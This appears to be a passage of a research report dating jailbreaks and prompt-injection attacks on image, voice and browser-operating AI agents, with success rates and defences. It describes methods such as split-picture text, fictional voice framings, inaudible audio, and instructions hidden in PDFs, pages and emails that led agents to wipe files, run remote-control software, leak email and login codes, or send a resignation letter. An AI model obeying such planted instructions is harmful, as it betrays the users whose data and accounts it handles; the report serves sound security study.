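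FigStep also did better than images with optimised pixels. On three groups of questions for which typing had never worked against the Llama 2 system, FigStep succeeded 82%, 38% and 86% of the time. The method of Qi and colleagues succeeded 30%, 6% and 10% of the time, although they had designed their images to encourage harmful answers in general, not for each question.

Plain FigStep was much less effective against GPT-4V. The researchers attributed this to OpenAI's text-reading software. They then made one variant with text that was hard to see and another that split the words across several pictures, so no single picture contained a recognisable harmful phrase. They show an example of the split version working on 5 December 2023, 71 days after the launch. A later version of the paper adds results for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. The table gives the share of 50 questions on which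 each attack succeeded at least once in several tries.

| Model | Typed question | FigStep | Hard-to-see text | Split pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 18% | 34% | 52% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 28% | 48% | 56% | 62% |

These rates do not directly contradict OpenAI's 100% refusal result, because the two tests used different questions. Three of Gong and colleagues' ten topics were also requests for expert advice, which models often answer. But the rise from 34% to 70% on the same questions shows that OpenAI's screening was another narrow fix. The difference between GPT-4V's 70% and GPT-4o's 62% is only four questions, which is little sign of progress.

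Gong and colleagues tested defences on the open models, but none came close to being effective. Software could read the text in 89% of the pictures, but OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 30% of the extracted text as harmful. Adding a standing instruction to check images for harmful text reduced the attack's success rate from 90% to 80% on one model and from 82% to 64% on another, but left it at 92% on a third.

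### Text and image attacks on newer models

*Beyond Text* (Kumar, Jena and colleagues, October 2025) reused the split-picture attack on four newer models. Typed requests had little success. With split pictures, the attack succeeded against Meta's Llama 4 models on up to 89% of questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) dangers, and on up to 40.8% of more general harmful questions. It succeeded less often against GPT-4o and the Chinese model GLM-4.5V, with peak rates of 17% to 24% on CBRN questions.

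GPT-4o's lower rate does not establish that OpenAI had improved the model since the FigStep tests, because Kumar and colleagues used different questions and had an AI model judge the answers. When Gong and colleagues compared AI and human judges on the same attack, success rates were 18 to 20 percentage points lower with the AI judge. Kumar and colleagues work for Enkrypt AI, a security vendor with a commercial interest in finding weaknesses. Still, their results for Llama 4 show that a published attack could work on a major developer's models almost two years later.

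The strongest evidence of improvement is *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, January 2026), which also covers Grok 4.1 Fast. The report tested the models on three existing collections of image attacks, totaling 8,138 prompts, and used an automated classifier to judge the answers. Averaged across the three collections, GPT-5.2 gave a safe answer 97.24% of the time, while the other models ranged from 58.68% for Doubao 1.8 to 78.89% for Qwen3-VL.

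An unsafe rate of 2.76% would be below the 5% limit for effective mitigation, but GPT-5.2's rate on the largest collection, MM-SafetyBench, was 5.16%. More importantly, the attacks were not adaptive, since other researchers had prepared them in advance. Attacks that adjust an image in response to the model's answers were slow and unstable, so Ma and colleagues left them out. They thought it reasonable to expect GPT-5.2 to resist such attacks as well.

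Their results for text give reason to doubt this. They tried 30 text attacks on each of 100 harmful requests, including several that adapted over a conversation. GPT-5.2 withstood all 30 attacks on only 6% of the requests, and 54.26% of its answers were safe. Its excellent score on prepared image attacks is therefore weak evidence of how it would do against a persistent attacker. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues had found the same problem with published defences. The text attacks were harder than the image attacks, so the results don't show that images had become safer than text.

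Another test measured change over time by giving the same prompts to successive models. Twenty-six professional red teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses, wrote 363 pairs of prompts, each with one text-only prompt and one that included an image. Human raters scored each answer from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful) without knowing which model had written it. They gave 82,256 ratings over the two rounds. The table shows the attack success rates.

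| Earlier and later model | With an image | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-5 | 9%, 27% | 30%, 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5%, 19% | 12%, 20% |
| Pixtral 12B, Pixtral Large | 61%, 50% | 63%, 60% |
| Qwen VL Plus, Qwen Omni | 47%, 35% | 31%, 33% |

With images, success rates tripled for the GPT models and almost quadrupled for the Claude models. But even a "mildly harmful" rating counted as a success, which makes the GPT result look worse than it was. Across both kinds of prompt, the share of ratings at "moderately harmful" or above fell from 15.2% for GPT-4o to 12.7% for GPT-5. For the Claude models, that share rose from 5.7% to 8.2%, so their deterioration was not limited to mild ratings.

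A change in how the models decline requests may explain part of the increase. GPT-4o gave a standard refusal in 63% of the rated answers, and GPT-5 did so in fewer than 1%. A model that discusses a request without fully granting it gives raters more to object to. The raters also changed between rounds, from a group of 17 to one of 12, and they agreed with each other less often about GPT-5 than about GPT-4o. The published figures are also inconsistent. The paper's main text puts GPT-4o's success rates at 6.7% with images and 4.3% without, while its appendix has the 9% and 30% shown here. The reported increases match the appendix.

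This test also reveals less about images than the table suggests. In 211 of the 363 image prompts, the harmful request was typed and the picture was harmless. Only 89 put text inside the picture, as FigStep does. The red teamers did not adapt their prompts to the later models, and the test did not cover prompt injection or the extra safeguards in consumer products. The results are good evidence that a new model can do worse than its predecessor on the same prompts, but they cannot show how well either would resist a new attack.

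### The three dates for images

OpenAI released image input in ChatGPT on 25 September 2023, and the first attack was published by 14 October, an attack lag of at most 19 days. Measured from the release to developers on 6 November, the lag is negative, because demonstrations in ChatGPT had already shown that the same model was vulnerable. Research on open models had made the general weakness public in June, between 87 and 116 days before the ChatGPT release.

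Images still have no date of effective mitigation. GPT-5.2's result in January 2026 comes closest, but it covers only jailbreaks that other researchers had prepared in advance. There is no comparable published result for instructions planted in a picture that a user uploads to a chatbot. Tests of agents that read screenshots are a separate case because those agents can also act on what they see.

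| Release counted from | Release | First published attack | Effective mitigation | Attack lag | Mitigation lag on 5 December 2026 | Exposure window on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 25 September 2023 | by 14 October 2023 | none | at most 19 days | at least 1,148 days | at least 1,167 days |
| Developer access | 6 November 2023 | by 14 October 2023 | none | −23 days or earlier | at least 1,148 days | at least 1,125 days |

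## Speech, from May 2024

OpenAI announced GPT-4o, a model that can listen and speak as well as read and write, on 13 May 2024. Sixteen days later, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Voice Jailbreak Attacks Against GPT-4o* that short spoken stories could get ChatGPT's voice mode to answer most of their forbidden questions. Most paying users did not get the announced speech feature until late September, and the researchers had almost certainly attacked an older voice mode in the same app, so this was probably not another short attack lag.

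### Two voice modes in one app

ChatGPT's first voice mode began reaching paying users on 25 September 2023, the same day as image input, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. It used one model to turn the user's speech into text, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 to write a reply, and a third model to read the reply aloud. The GPT model received only text, so it could not detect tone, background noise or whether several people were speaking, as OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) explains.

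GPT-4o replaces the chain with a single neural network that OpenAI trained on text, images and sound together. In this design, called native speech, the model processes the recording directly and can produce laughter or singing. It responds to speech in 0.32 seconds on average, compared with 5.4 seconds for the chain with GPT-4.

On 13 May OpenAI released only GPT-4o's text and image features because it wanted more time for technical and safety work before releasing audio. Users could still select GPT-4o in the phone app and tap a headphone icon to talk to it. Willison (2024), in *ChatGPT in “4o” mode is not running the new features yet*, explained that the icon opened the old voice mode, with GPT-4o now writing the replies. On 16 May OpenAI added a notice to the app that a new voice mode was coming.

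Shen and colleagues ran all their tests through the phone app over ten days. They described their target as the new end-to-end system, but only OpenAI and a few partners had access to that in May. When they asked the same questions in neutral, female and male synthetic voices, the success rates were identical in every category. That result also fits the older chain, because all three voices would produce the same transcript.

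Native speech reached a small group of paying users on 30 July, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls out advanced Voice Mode* (2024). The wider release to Plus and Team subscribers began on 24 September (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of Advanced Voice to All Plus and Team Subscribers*). EU subscribers got access on 22 October, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT Advanced Voice Mode now available in the EU* (2024) reports.

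| Event counted as the release | Date | Attack lag, using the study of 29 May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Older voice mode | 25 September 2023 | 247 days |
| Announcement of GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 16 days |
| Limited preview of native speech | 30 July 2024 | −62 days |
| Wider release of native speech | 24 September 2024 | −118 days |

The 16-day figure is correct only for GPT-4o as the middle model in the old chain. The negative figures would mean that researchers broke native speech before the public could use it, which this study doesn't show. The study can date an attack on the older voice mode, for which 247 days is an upper limit.

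### Why short stories worked and long prompts failed

The researchers work at CISPA, a German centre for information security. They chose 30 questions that OpenAI's rules forbid, five each on illegal activity, hate speech, physical harm, fraud, pornography and privacy violations. A laptop about ten centimetres from the phone played each question in synthetic speech. Two of the researchers then judged whether ChatGPT had answered it.

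When the researchers asked the questions directly, ChatGPT answered 7 of 30, a success rate of 0.233. They then read out five text jailbreaks that had worked well against earlier models, combining each with every question, and 5 of these 150 attempts succeeded (0.033). Finally, they wrote three short fictional framings, each with a setting, a character for ChatGPT to play and a plot that contained the forbidden request. These succeeded in 70 of 90 attempts (0.778), with the highest rate for fraud (0.933) and the lowest for pornography (0.467).

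The text jailbreaks failed partly because they were long. They averaged 422 words and took 171 seconds to speak, while the stories averaged 25 words and eight seconds. ChatGPT treated a pause between sentences as the end of the user's turn, so it sometimes replied before hearing the forbidden question. It also briefly refused most of the long prompts, even when the researchers attached a harmless arithmetic question to them. OpenAI may therefore have been screening for the wording of known jailbreaks.

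The rise from 0.033 to 0.778 overstates the stories' effect, because the lower figure comes from long prompts that did worse than plain questions. The stories succeeded a little more than three times as often as plain questions. The researchers did not test typed versions of the stories. These would probably have worked about as well, since the old chain passed only text to GPT-4o, so the study provides little evidence about weaknesses in speech itself. But it shows that a jailbreak has to be short to be practical in conversation.

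### What OpenAI tested before the wider release

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), dated 8 August, came out nine days into the limited preview and 47 days before the wider release. More than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, had examined successive versions of the model from early March to late June. In the last of four phases, 65 of them used the new voice mode in the iPhone app.

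OpenAI also converted its existing text safety tests into synthetic speech. GPT-4o avoided unsafe answers 95% of the time with text requests and 93% of the time with spoken ones. Its refusals were equally consistent across a varied set of voices, including 27 English samples from speakers in many countries. These results are better than those of the early open image models, in which safety training on text often failed to carry over to pictures.

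Clean synthetic speech is an easy test, and OpenAI acknowledged that it might not represent unusual intonation, background noise or people talking over each other. In 2025 Kumar and colleagues found that simply converting a request to audio could succeed on 25% of technical queries, although the weaknesses varied between developers.

Several safeguards in the system card act on the model's output. In testing, GPT-4o occasionally imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI therefore trained it to use a few preset voices and added a classifier that ends the conversation if the output does not match the chosen voice. The classifier caught every meaningful deviation in OpenAI's internal tests. Other filters blocked music, and during the preview OpenAI instructed the model not to sing.

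For harmful content, OpenAI transcribed both sides of the conversation and ran its existing text moderation on the transcripts. Detecting harmful content is harder than checking a voice against a short list, and the filter has the same limitation as the old chain because it processes only words.

The system card also gives an early warning about native speech, citing anecdotal evidence that poor-quality recordings, background noise, echoes and interruptions made the model's safety behaviour less reliable. OpenAI's countermeasures were still at an early stage. The card gives no success rate or example, so the warning does not count as a published attack.

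### What a transcript leaves out

Two recordings of the same words in different tones of voice produce the same transcript, so a filter that reads only the transcript must treat them alike. A native speech model receives the audio itself and may therefore refuse one recording but give a harmful answer to the other.

In *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs* (2026), researchers changed how a request sounded but not its words. Emotional or commanding delivery succeeded against GPT-4o in 15 of 95 cases (about 16%), compared with about 2% for control recordings of the same words. For Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the rate was 21.2%, compared with at most 3.4% for the controls. The researchers treat these comparisons between models as descriptive. They also tested human speakers coached to sound panicked, and 25 of 60 recordings produced harmful answers, though the recordings came from only three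 people reading the same 20 prompts.

A text filter can still block these recordings if the words are openly harmful. Tone matters most for requests that pass the filter and that the model itself must refuse.

*JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that accents from outside the United States tended to raise attack success, probably because the models were trained on less speech in those accents. Attackers can also add optimised noise to the audio, much as they adjust the pixels of an image, and a listener may not notice the change.

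Some attacks are inaudible to people. *Sirens' Whisper* (2026) used sound near the upper limit of human hearing to deliver jailbreaks to open and commercial models, including native speech models. The paper tested the method on xAI's Grok-4 with background noise and with different distances and recording devices. Ordinary text jailbreaks again transferred poorly, in part because wording produced by automated optimisation became unintelligible when spoken. Somebody other than the user could also play an inaudible attack, which makes it relevant to prompt injection.

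A model's design affects how much an attacker can do with sound. Some models convert a recording into continuous numbers, while others convert it into tokens, as language models do with text. According to *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), continuous numbers preserve nuances of speech but give attackers more to manipulate, whereas tokens may discard sounds that matter for safety. Peng and colleagues thought models using tokens might inherit more of their safety training on text, because spoken and written tokens are closer together inside the model.

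### JALMBench and attacks on native speech

Peng and colleagues released JALMBench, a common set of tests for audio models, on 23 May 2025. It covers 12 models, including GPT-4o's native audio, and contains more than 268 hours of recordings. The researchers applied eight existing attacks, four designed for text and four for audio, to 50 harmful requests. GPT-4o also scored each answer from 1 (safest) to 5 (most unsafe), and an attack counted as successful if the answer scored 4 or higher.

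The four text attacks succeeded 49.7% of the time on average when typed and 37.5% when spoken, while the four audio attacks averaged 72.9%. The longest text attack averaged 330 seconds when spoken, too long for the models to process, and did worse than the plain spoken request. This supports CISPA's finding about long prompts, this time on models that process sound directly.

None of the 50 plain spoken requests succeeded against GPT-4o's native audio. Trying 18 edited versions of each recording, with changes such as speed, tone and added noise, raised the success rate to 4%. With 600 random variations, it reached 64%. If every attempt were independent and equally likely to work, a success rate of about 0.17% per attempt would produce that result. Native speech that is secure against a casual user could therefore still fail against a program that keeps trying.

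The strongest attack, AdvWave, succeeded on every request to GPT-4o and on 97.3% of requests across all the models. But the version used for these results rewrote the request as text over 30 rounds before turning it into speech, so much of its success comes from wording, although Peng and colleagues classify it as an audio attack. The 600 variations are better evidence that changes in sound alone can defeat the model's refusals.

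### How much the defences helped

Peng and colleagues tested five defences, three that added warnings to the prompt and two that filtered the model's answers. The warnings improved average safety by 11.3% and the filters by 11.4%. Neither kind did well against attacks that repeatedly changed the request, and the warnings also made the models worse at ordinary tasks. At the time, the researchers knew of no defence designed specifically to stop jailbreaks of audio models.

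A year later, *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models with 100 harmful and 100 harmless spoken requests. It compared a warning prompt with VoiceShield, a classifier that screens recordings before they reach the model. Every row of the table except the last shows attack success rates. In the two searches, the attacker had 20 tries at each request and succeeded if any of them worked.

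| Test | No defence | VoiceShield | Warning prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain spoken request | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Fictional or role-play framing | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
| Search over voices, accents, emotions and languages | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
| Search over edits to the sound | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% |
| Harmless requests refused | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% |

VoiceShield helped against harmful wording but barely affected the attack that searched over ways of speaking. The warning prompt worked much better against every attack in the table, but it also made the model refuse almost half of the harmless requests, and few people would keep using a voice assistant that did that.

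Fiction, the technique CISPA had used in 2024, still worked against native speech models two years later. An attempt took about 12 seconds in total, compared with 75 seconds for the search over voices.

Feng and colleagues did not test commercial products, which may have stronger safeguards. Their attacks were also not adaptive, which favoured the defences, but neither defence kept every attack's success rate below 5%.

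Newer defences work inside the model. *AEGIS* (September 2026) evaluated one that uses the model's internal signals to detect or resist jailbreaks. The paper tested it on six open models, including a small version of Google's Gemma 4, but compared it with rival defences on only one model, Qwen2-Audio, because several rivals needed internal access or additional training. Developers of commercial models have that access to their own systems, but this kind of test cannot establish how well their products are protected.

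Luo and colleagues conclude from their survey that research on attacks is far ahead of research on defences, which they call "limited and reactive". This is a judgement about the literature and does not measure the security of any product, but the benchmarks support it. JALMBench included four audio-specific attacks and no audio-specific defences. By 2026 researchers had developed several such defences, but the published tests still left large gaps. The imbalance is partly inherent, since an attack paper needs only one successful method and a defence has to withstand many.

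OpenAI changed ChatGPT's voice mode again on 8 July 2026 by releasing GPT-Live-1, which listens and speaks at the same time and passes harder questions to a separate reasoning model, according to *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*. None of the tests described here covers GPT-Live-1. In the developer version, the voice model can also pass tool calls to a text model such as GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*. A successful attack on a voice assistant with tools could trigger an action as well as a harmful answer.

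### The three dates for speech

JALMBench, by Peng and colleagues, shows that attacks on GPT-4o's native audio were public by 23 May 2025, so the attack lag is at most 241 days from the wider release of native speech. The true lag is probably shorter, because they reused methods that other researchers had already published. They tested the model that OpenAI offers to developers, so their success rates may not apply to the ChatGPT app.

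Speech has no date of effective mitigation. OpenAI's voice classifier prevents unauthorised voices but does not prevent jailbreaks, and no published test shows that a commercial speech product holds the success rate of adaptive attacks to 5%.

| Release counted from | Release | First published attack | Effective mitigation | Attack lag | Mitigation lag on 5 December 2026 | Exposure window on 5 December 2026 |
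|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited preview | 30 July 2024 | by 23 May 2025 | none | at most 297 days | at least 561 days | at least 858 days |
| Wider release | 24 September 2024 | by 23 May 2025 | none | at most 241 days | at least 561 days | at least 802 days |

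## Agents that operate a screen or browser, October 2024 to December 2025

On 22 October 2024, Anthropic released computer use. Whereas plug-ins and the Model Context Protocol gave a model only the tools built for it, computer use let Claude operate ordinary software through a screen, mouse and keyboard, as a person does. By the end of 2025, OpenAI, Perplexity and Anthropic had released five more agents that operated software this way, most of which worked only in a web browser.

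### From screenshot to click

A computer-use agent works in a loop. The user gives it a task, and software sends the model a screenshot. The model chooses the next action and, for a click, works out how many pixels across and down the cursor has to move. The software makes the click, takes a new screenshot and sends it back. The loop repeats until the model determines that the task is finished.

Anthropic trained Claude to operate a screen using a few simple programs, including a calculator and a text editor, and was surprised by how quickly the skill carried over to other software. The first version still scored only 14.9% on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks on which people generally score 70% to 75%.

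Any screenshot may contain text written by a stranger, and the model reads it along with the user's request. In a chatbot without tools, an injected instruction mostly affects what the model writes, but a computer-use agent can act on it in the next step. If the user is logged in to an email account, the agent can open the messages, go to another site and type them in. A browser agent with the user's logins therefore has the whole "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out.

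Browsers normally stop code on one website from reading data on another. Chaikin and Sahib point out in *Agentic Browser Security* that this protection is useless against a hijacked agent, because the agent moves between sites with the user's privileges.

### The first attacks on Claude computer use

Anthropic had warned of this problem on launch day, saying that Claude might encounter injected instructions in screenshots from computers connected to the internet. It had trained the model to resist them, but its model card, which Willison (2024) quoted a day later, still recommended that developers run Claude on a separate virtual machine, limit its access to sensitive data and the internet, and keep a person involved in sensitive tasks. *Computer use*, an Anthropic guide for developers, acknowledges that Claude will sometimes follow commands in a web page or image even when they conflict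 with the user's instructions.

Anthropic released computer use anyway because it thought it was better to face such problems while its models were still fairly weak than to introduce the feature in a model that already posed much more serious risks.

Martin, who works for the security company HiddenLayer, published his attack two days after the release. He asked Claude to set up software by following the instructions in a PDF, which also contained a command to delete every file on the computer. Claude identified the command as dangerous and stopped. Martin disguised the command and added a claim that the computer was a test environment where dangerous commands were acceptable. Claude then ran the command and wiped the file system, though only in an isolated copy of Linux. HiddenLayer sells software that detects such attacks, and Martin's post recommends it.

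Rehberger's attack, public by 25 October, worked without disguising its instructions. He first tried to get Claude to download a program with a system command, but Claude objected that the address was untrusted. He then put up a web page that asked the reader to download a "support tool" and launch it. Claude clicked the link, searched for the downloaded file when it could not find it, made the file executable, and ran it. The program connected the computer to a server from which Rehberger could control it, as he describes on Embrace The Red. Neither researcher measured how often his attack worked.

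### Is it an injection if the agent only did what the page asked?

The security writer Daniel Miessler doubted that Rehberger's demonstration was a prompt injection. He argued that computer use is designed to follow instructions, and the page contained an instruction to run a program. In his view, Claude had obeyed a dangerous command, much as a computer deletes its files when its owner enters the command to do so.

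Miessler (2024), in *UL NO. 456*, withdrew the objection four days later. He had assumed that the user told Claude to do whatever the website said, but the user had only asked it to load the page. Someone who makes that request expects ordinary browsing, not a download. Under Miessler's revised definition, an injection has occurred if crafted input caused a harmful difference between what the person making the request expected and what happened.

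That settles Rehberger's case, but Martin's is less clear. His user asked Claude to follow the instructions in the PDF, so obeying some of them was part of the task. It was still an attack, because nobody who asks for help with an installation expects to lose every file. But a rule that agents must ignore all instructions in documents would have blocked the legitimate part of the task along with the attack. The agent has to judge which instructions the user intended it to follow, sometimes from a single short sentence.

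### Operator and ChatGPT agent

OpenAI launched Operator, an agent that controls a web browser on OpenAI's servers, on 23 January 2025 as a research preview for subscribers paying $200 a month. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) treats prompt injection as one of three main risks, alongside harmful requests from users and the model's own mistakes. On 100 typical tasks, with no attacker and no safeguards, the model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Five of those were hard to reverse or possibly severe, such as sending an email to the wrong person.

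OpenAI tested resistance to prompt injection with 31 scenarios that had worked against earlier versions of the model. The model was susceptible in 62% of cases without safeguards, 47% with warnings in its instructions, and 23% in its final version. OpenAI's staff reviewed the remaining failures by hand and thought only one was truly concerning.

A separate monitor watched the screen and paused Operator if it detected a likely injection. It caught 76 of 77 attempts and wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 ordinary screens. If errors were independent, a task that took 50 screens would have a 15% chance of at least one needless interruption. Operator also asked the user to confirm consequential actions in 92% of the cases where it should have. On sensitive sites such as email, it stopped if the user looked at something else.

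The monitor's 99% detection rate was measured on 77 attempts from OpenAI's own testing sessions. The rate had been 79% until OpenAI updated the monitor in response to new discoveries in one session, raising it to 99% in a day. The 79% rate is probably the better guide to how the monitor would handle an attack it had not seen before.

Rehberger soon found one. In Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Operator*, he explains that Operator often asked for confirmation before it submitted a form but hardly ever before it typed, so he built a page that sent him whatever anyone entered as they typed it. He put the injected instructions in a public bug report on GitHub, which a programmer might ask Operator to investigate. Operator read the report, opened the settings page of another site where the user was logged in, copied the user's private email address and typed it into Rehberger's page. A similar attack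 on a travel booking site obtained a home address and phone number.

Willison linked to the attack on 17 February, 25 days after Operator launched. Rehberger had sent OpenAI the details about three weeks earlier, so he had a working attack within days of the launch. His tests sometimes triggered the monitor, but the refined versions he tried a few days later often worked. The demonstrations stopped working about a week before he published them. OpenAI did not tell him what it had changed, and he thought other ways past the defences very likely remained.

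When OpenAI later moved Operator to a newer model, o3, susceptibility on the 31 scenarios fell only from 23% to 20%. OpenAI kept the same monitor, which it called the primary layer of defence.

In July 2025, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT agent, which combined Operator's browser, Deep Research, a terminal for running code, and connectors to services such as Google Drive. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), dated 17 July, warns that a successful injection could do more harm than in earlier products because the agent could use more tools at once. The table shows how often each model resisted attacks in the visual browser, without help from monitors or confirmations.

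| Attack | Operator with GPT-4o | Operator with o3 | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions on a page | 82% | 89% | 95% |
| Theft of data already in the conversation | 75% | 80% | 78% |
| Theft of data the agent has to fetch first | 58% | 75% | 67% |

ChatGPT agent was better than either version of Operator at ignoring stray instructions. It was worse than the o3 version at resisting both kinds of data theft, even though it had access to more data. OpenAI relied on other safeguards to compensate. It turned off ChatGPT's memory for the agent, restricted what the terminal could download, and kept the monitors, confirmations and supervised mode. But it published no success rate for attacks on the complete product, and it withheld details of the attacks its testers had found to avoid helping others repeat them.

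### Comet and the audit before its launch

Perplexity, an AI search company, released its Comet browser on 9 July 2025 to subscribers paying $200 a month and some people on a waiting list. It made the browser free for everyone on 2 October, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity releases Comet browser globally at no cost*. Comet's assistant can read pages, search the browsing history and operate sites where the user is logged in. The *Comet* entry in the AI Agent Index, a public catalogue of agents, lists no published safety results and no outside testing.

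However, Perplexity had hired the security firm Trail of Bits, which attacked Comet in April 2025, three months before the launch. Trail of Bits made the test public the following February in *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026). Its testers built several attacks that made Comet send a user's Gmail messages to the attacker when the user asked it to summarise a page.

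The testers disguised their instructions as guidance for summarising the page, a security check, a system message and a user request. One fake system message worked only because of the testers' typing errors. When they corrected the spelling, Comet recognised the message as fraudulent. A defence that depends on such details is hard to trust, because nobody can predict which small change will defeat it.

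Perplexity's head of security credited Trail of Bits with helping the company "identify and close these gaps before launch". Yet on 25 July, 16 days after Comet's release, Artem Chaikin of Brave, which makes a competing browser and was developing its own agent, found a very similar attack. He hid instructions in a Reddit comment. When a user clicked Comet's button to summarise the page, the assistant looked up the user's email address, requested a login code for their Perplexity account, read the code in Gmail and posted both as a reply to the comment. An attacker could then take over the account.

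Perplexity introduced a fix two days after Brave's report, but Brave found the fix incomplete the next day. By 13 August the flaw appeared to be fixed, and Brave published the attack on 20 August. After further tests, Chaikin and Sahib added that Perplexity still had not fully fixed the flaw. Brave had a commercial reason to criticise Comet, but Trail of Bits had found the same weakness while working for Perplexity.

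The security company Guardio published its own tests of Comet on the same day, according to Windows Central's *A perfect trust chain gone rogue*. In *Scamlexity*, Guardio built a fake Walmart shop and told Comet to buy an Apple Watch there. In some runs Comet refused or asked the user to finish the purchase, while in others it entered the user's saved address and card details without asking. This was fraud rather than prompt injection, because the user had asked for the purchase and Comet failed to notice that the shop was fake. In another test, which did use prompt injection, Comet followed instructions hidden in a page with a fake CAPTCHA and downloaded a harmless file.

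Perplexity had known about Comet's weakness since April. Comet's early users were worse off than Operator's, because OpenAI had published test results showing how often injections got past its model. Users who know the risk can at least log out of email before using the agent.

Brave published another attack on Comet on 21 October, this time using screenshot text too faint for people to see (PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*). Brave, as quoted by Willison, called indirect prompt injection "a systemic challenge facing the entire category of AI-powered browsers". Comet could still be deceived in 2026, when Guardio reported automatically generating a phishing trap for it in under four minutes (*AgenticBlabbering*).

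### The Claude for Chrome pilot

On 26 August 2025, six days after the Comet reports, Anthropic began testing an extension that let Claude operate the Chrome browser. It published its test results the same day. It limited the pilot to 1,000 subscribers on its Max plan and said it had to fix some vulnerabilities before a general release.

Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes 123 test cases based on 29 attack scenarios. In one, an email claimed that messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and Claude deleted the user's emails without asking. Overall, the attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time before Anthropic added new safeguards and 11.2% afterwards. The safeguards included revising Claude's instructions for handling sensitive data and blocking certain kinds of sites, such as financial services. Anthropic was also starting to test classifiers to detect suspicious instructions.

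All of these tests used an experimental autonomous mode. By default, Claude asked the user before it bought, published or shared anything, so an attack on an ordinary user of the pilot would often have needed that person's approval. The 11.2% rate was lower than the rate for Anthropic's original computer use feature, which developers had been using for ten months by then.

A smaller test covered four types of attack specific to browsers, such as form fields invisible to people and instructions in a tab's title. The new safeguards reduced these attacks' success rate from 35.7% to zero. The contrast with 11.2% suggests that Anthropic could protect Claude very well against particular tricks it had prepared for, but that a broader range of attacks still succeeded fairly often.

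By November, the rate had fallen to 1.4% with Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* describes the test, in which an adaptive attacker combined techniques known to be effective and had 100 attempts in each environment. The August test used different attacks, so its 11.2% is not directly comparable. But Anthropic also ran the new attacker against the extension's original configuration, and the new version did substantially better. Part of the improvement came from training Claude on simulated web pages that contained injections and rewarding it for refusing to follow them. The rest came from better classifiers, which also helped older Claude models.

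Anthropic then opened the extension to everyone on the Max plan, while saying that prompt injection was "far from a solved problem". In 2026, Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* reported a rate below 0.08% with Opus 4.8. That test again combined techniques already known to work, so it is weaker evidence of how Claude would handle a new one. Later that year, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* announced the release to all paid plans. A classifier now checked each action first, so Claude no longer needed a person to approve every one. As the measured risk fell, Anthropic let the agent do more without supervision, which makes any error in the measurements more harmful.

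### Atlas, October 2025

OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with ChatGPT built in, on 21 October 2025. Its agent mode, for paying subscribers, could click and type on the user's behalf. Futurism's *Agent Grift* reports that on the same day a security researcher known as P1njc70r got Atlas to produce words of his choosing. This showed that injected text could influence the assistant, but not that an attacker could make the agent do anything harmful.

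Other demonstrations soon followed. *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) mentions attacks that used a Google Doc and a link on the user's clipboard. The technology site TechSpot describes one that used the address bar, which accepts both web addresses and requests to ChatGPT. If a user pasted a deliberately malformed address, Atlas treated part of it as a trusted instruction from the user.

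OpenAI had warned about this kind of attack in July, in the system card for ChatGPT agent. The Atlas launch post mostly referred readers to that document, and Willison's biggest complaint in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) was the lack of detail. By the day after the launch, Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, had discussed the risk at length on social media. OpenAI had also learned from the attacks on its competitor. Sahib writes in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that Atlas included several protections Brave had recommended after its work on Comet.

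### OpenAI's automated attacker

Two months after the launch, OpenAI announced that it had strengthened Atlas against a new class of prompt injections, which it had discovered with its own AI attacker. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains the process.

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write prompt injections, and the model learned from which of its attacks succeeded. OpenAI chose this method because a serious attack, such as getting the agent to make a bank transfer, may take many steps, and the attacker finds out only at the end whether it worked.

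The attacker model could test an injection in a simulator before settling on it. The simulator ran the browser agent as if it had encountered the injected text. The attacker then received a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, revised the injection and tried again, usually several times. This gave OpenAI's attacker an advantage over a criminal, because people outside OpenAI can see what the agent does but not its full reasoning.

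OpenAI then trained new versions of the browser agent against the best attacks, concentrating on those that still worked, so that it would ignore the injected instructions and continue with the user's task. OpenAI also used the records of successful attacks to improve its monitoring and the safety instructions it gives the model. It released the retrained agent to all Atlas users and kept searching for new attacks.

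In OpenAI's example, the attacker placed a malicious email in the user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email, followed its instructions and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation. OpenAI reported that other attacks took tens or hundreds of steps and that some used strategies its human testers had not found.

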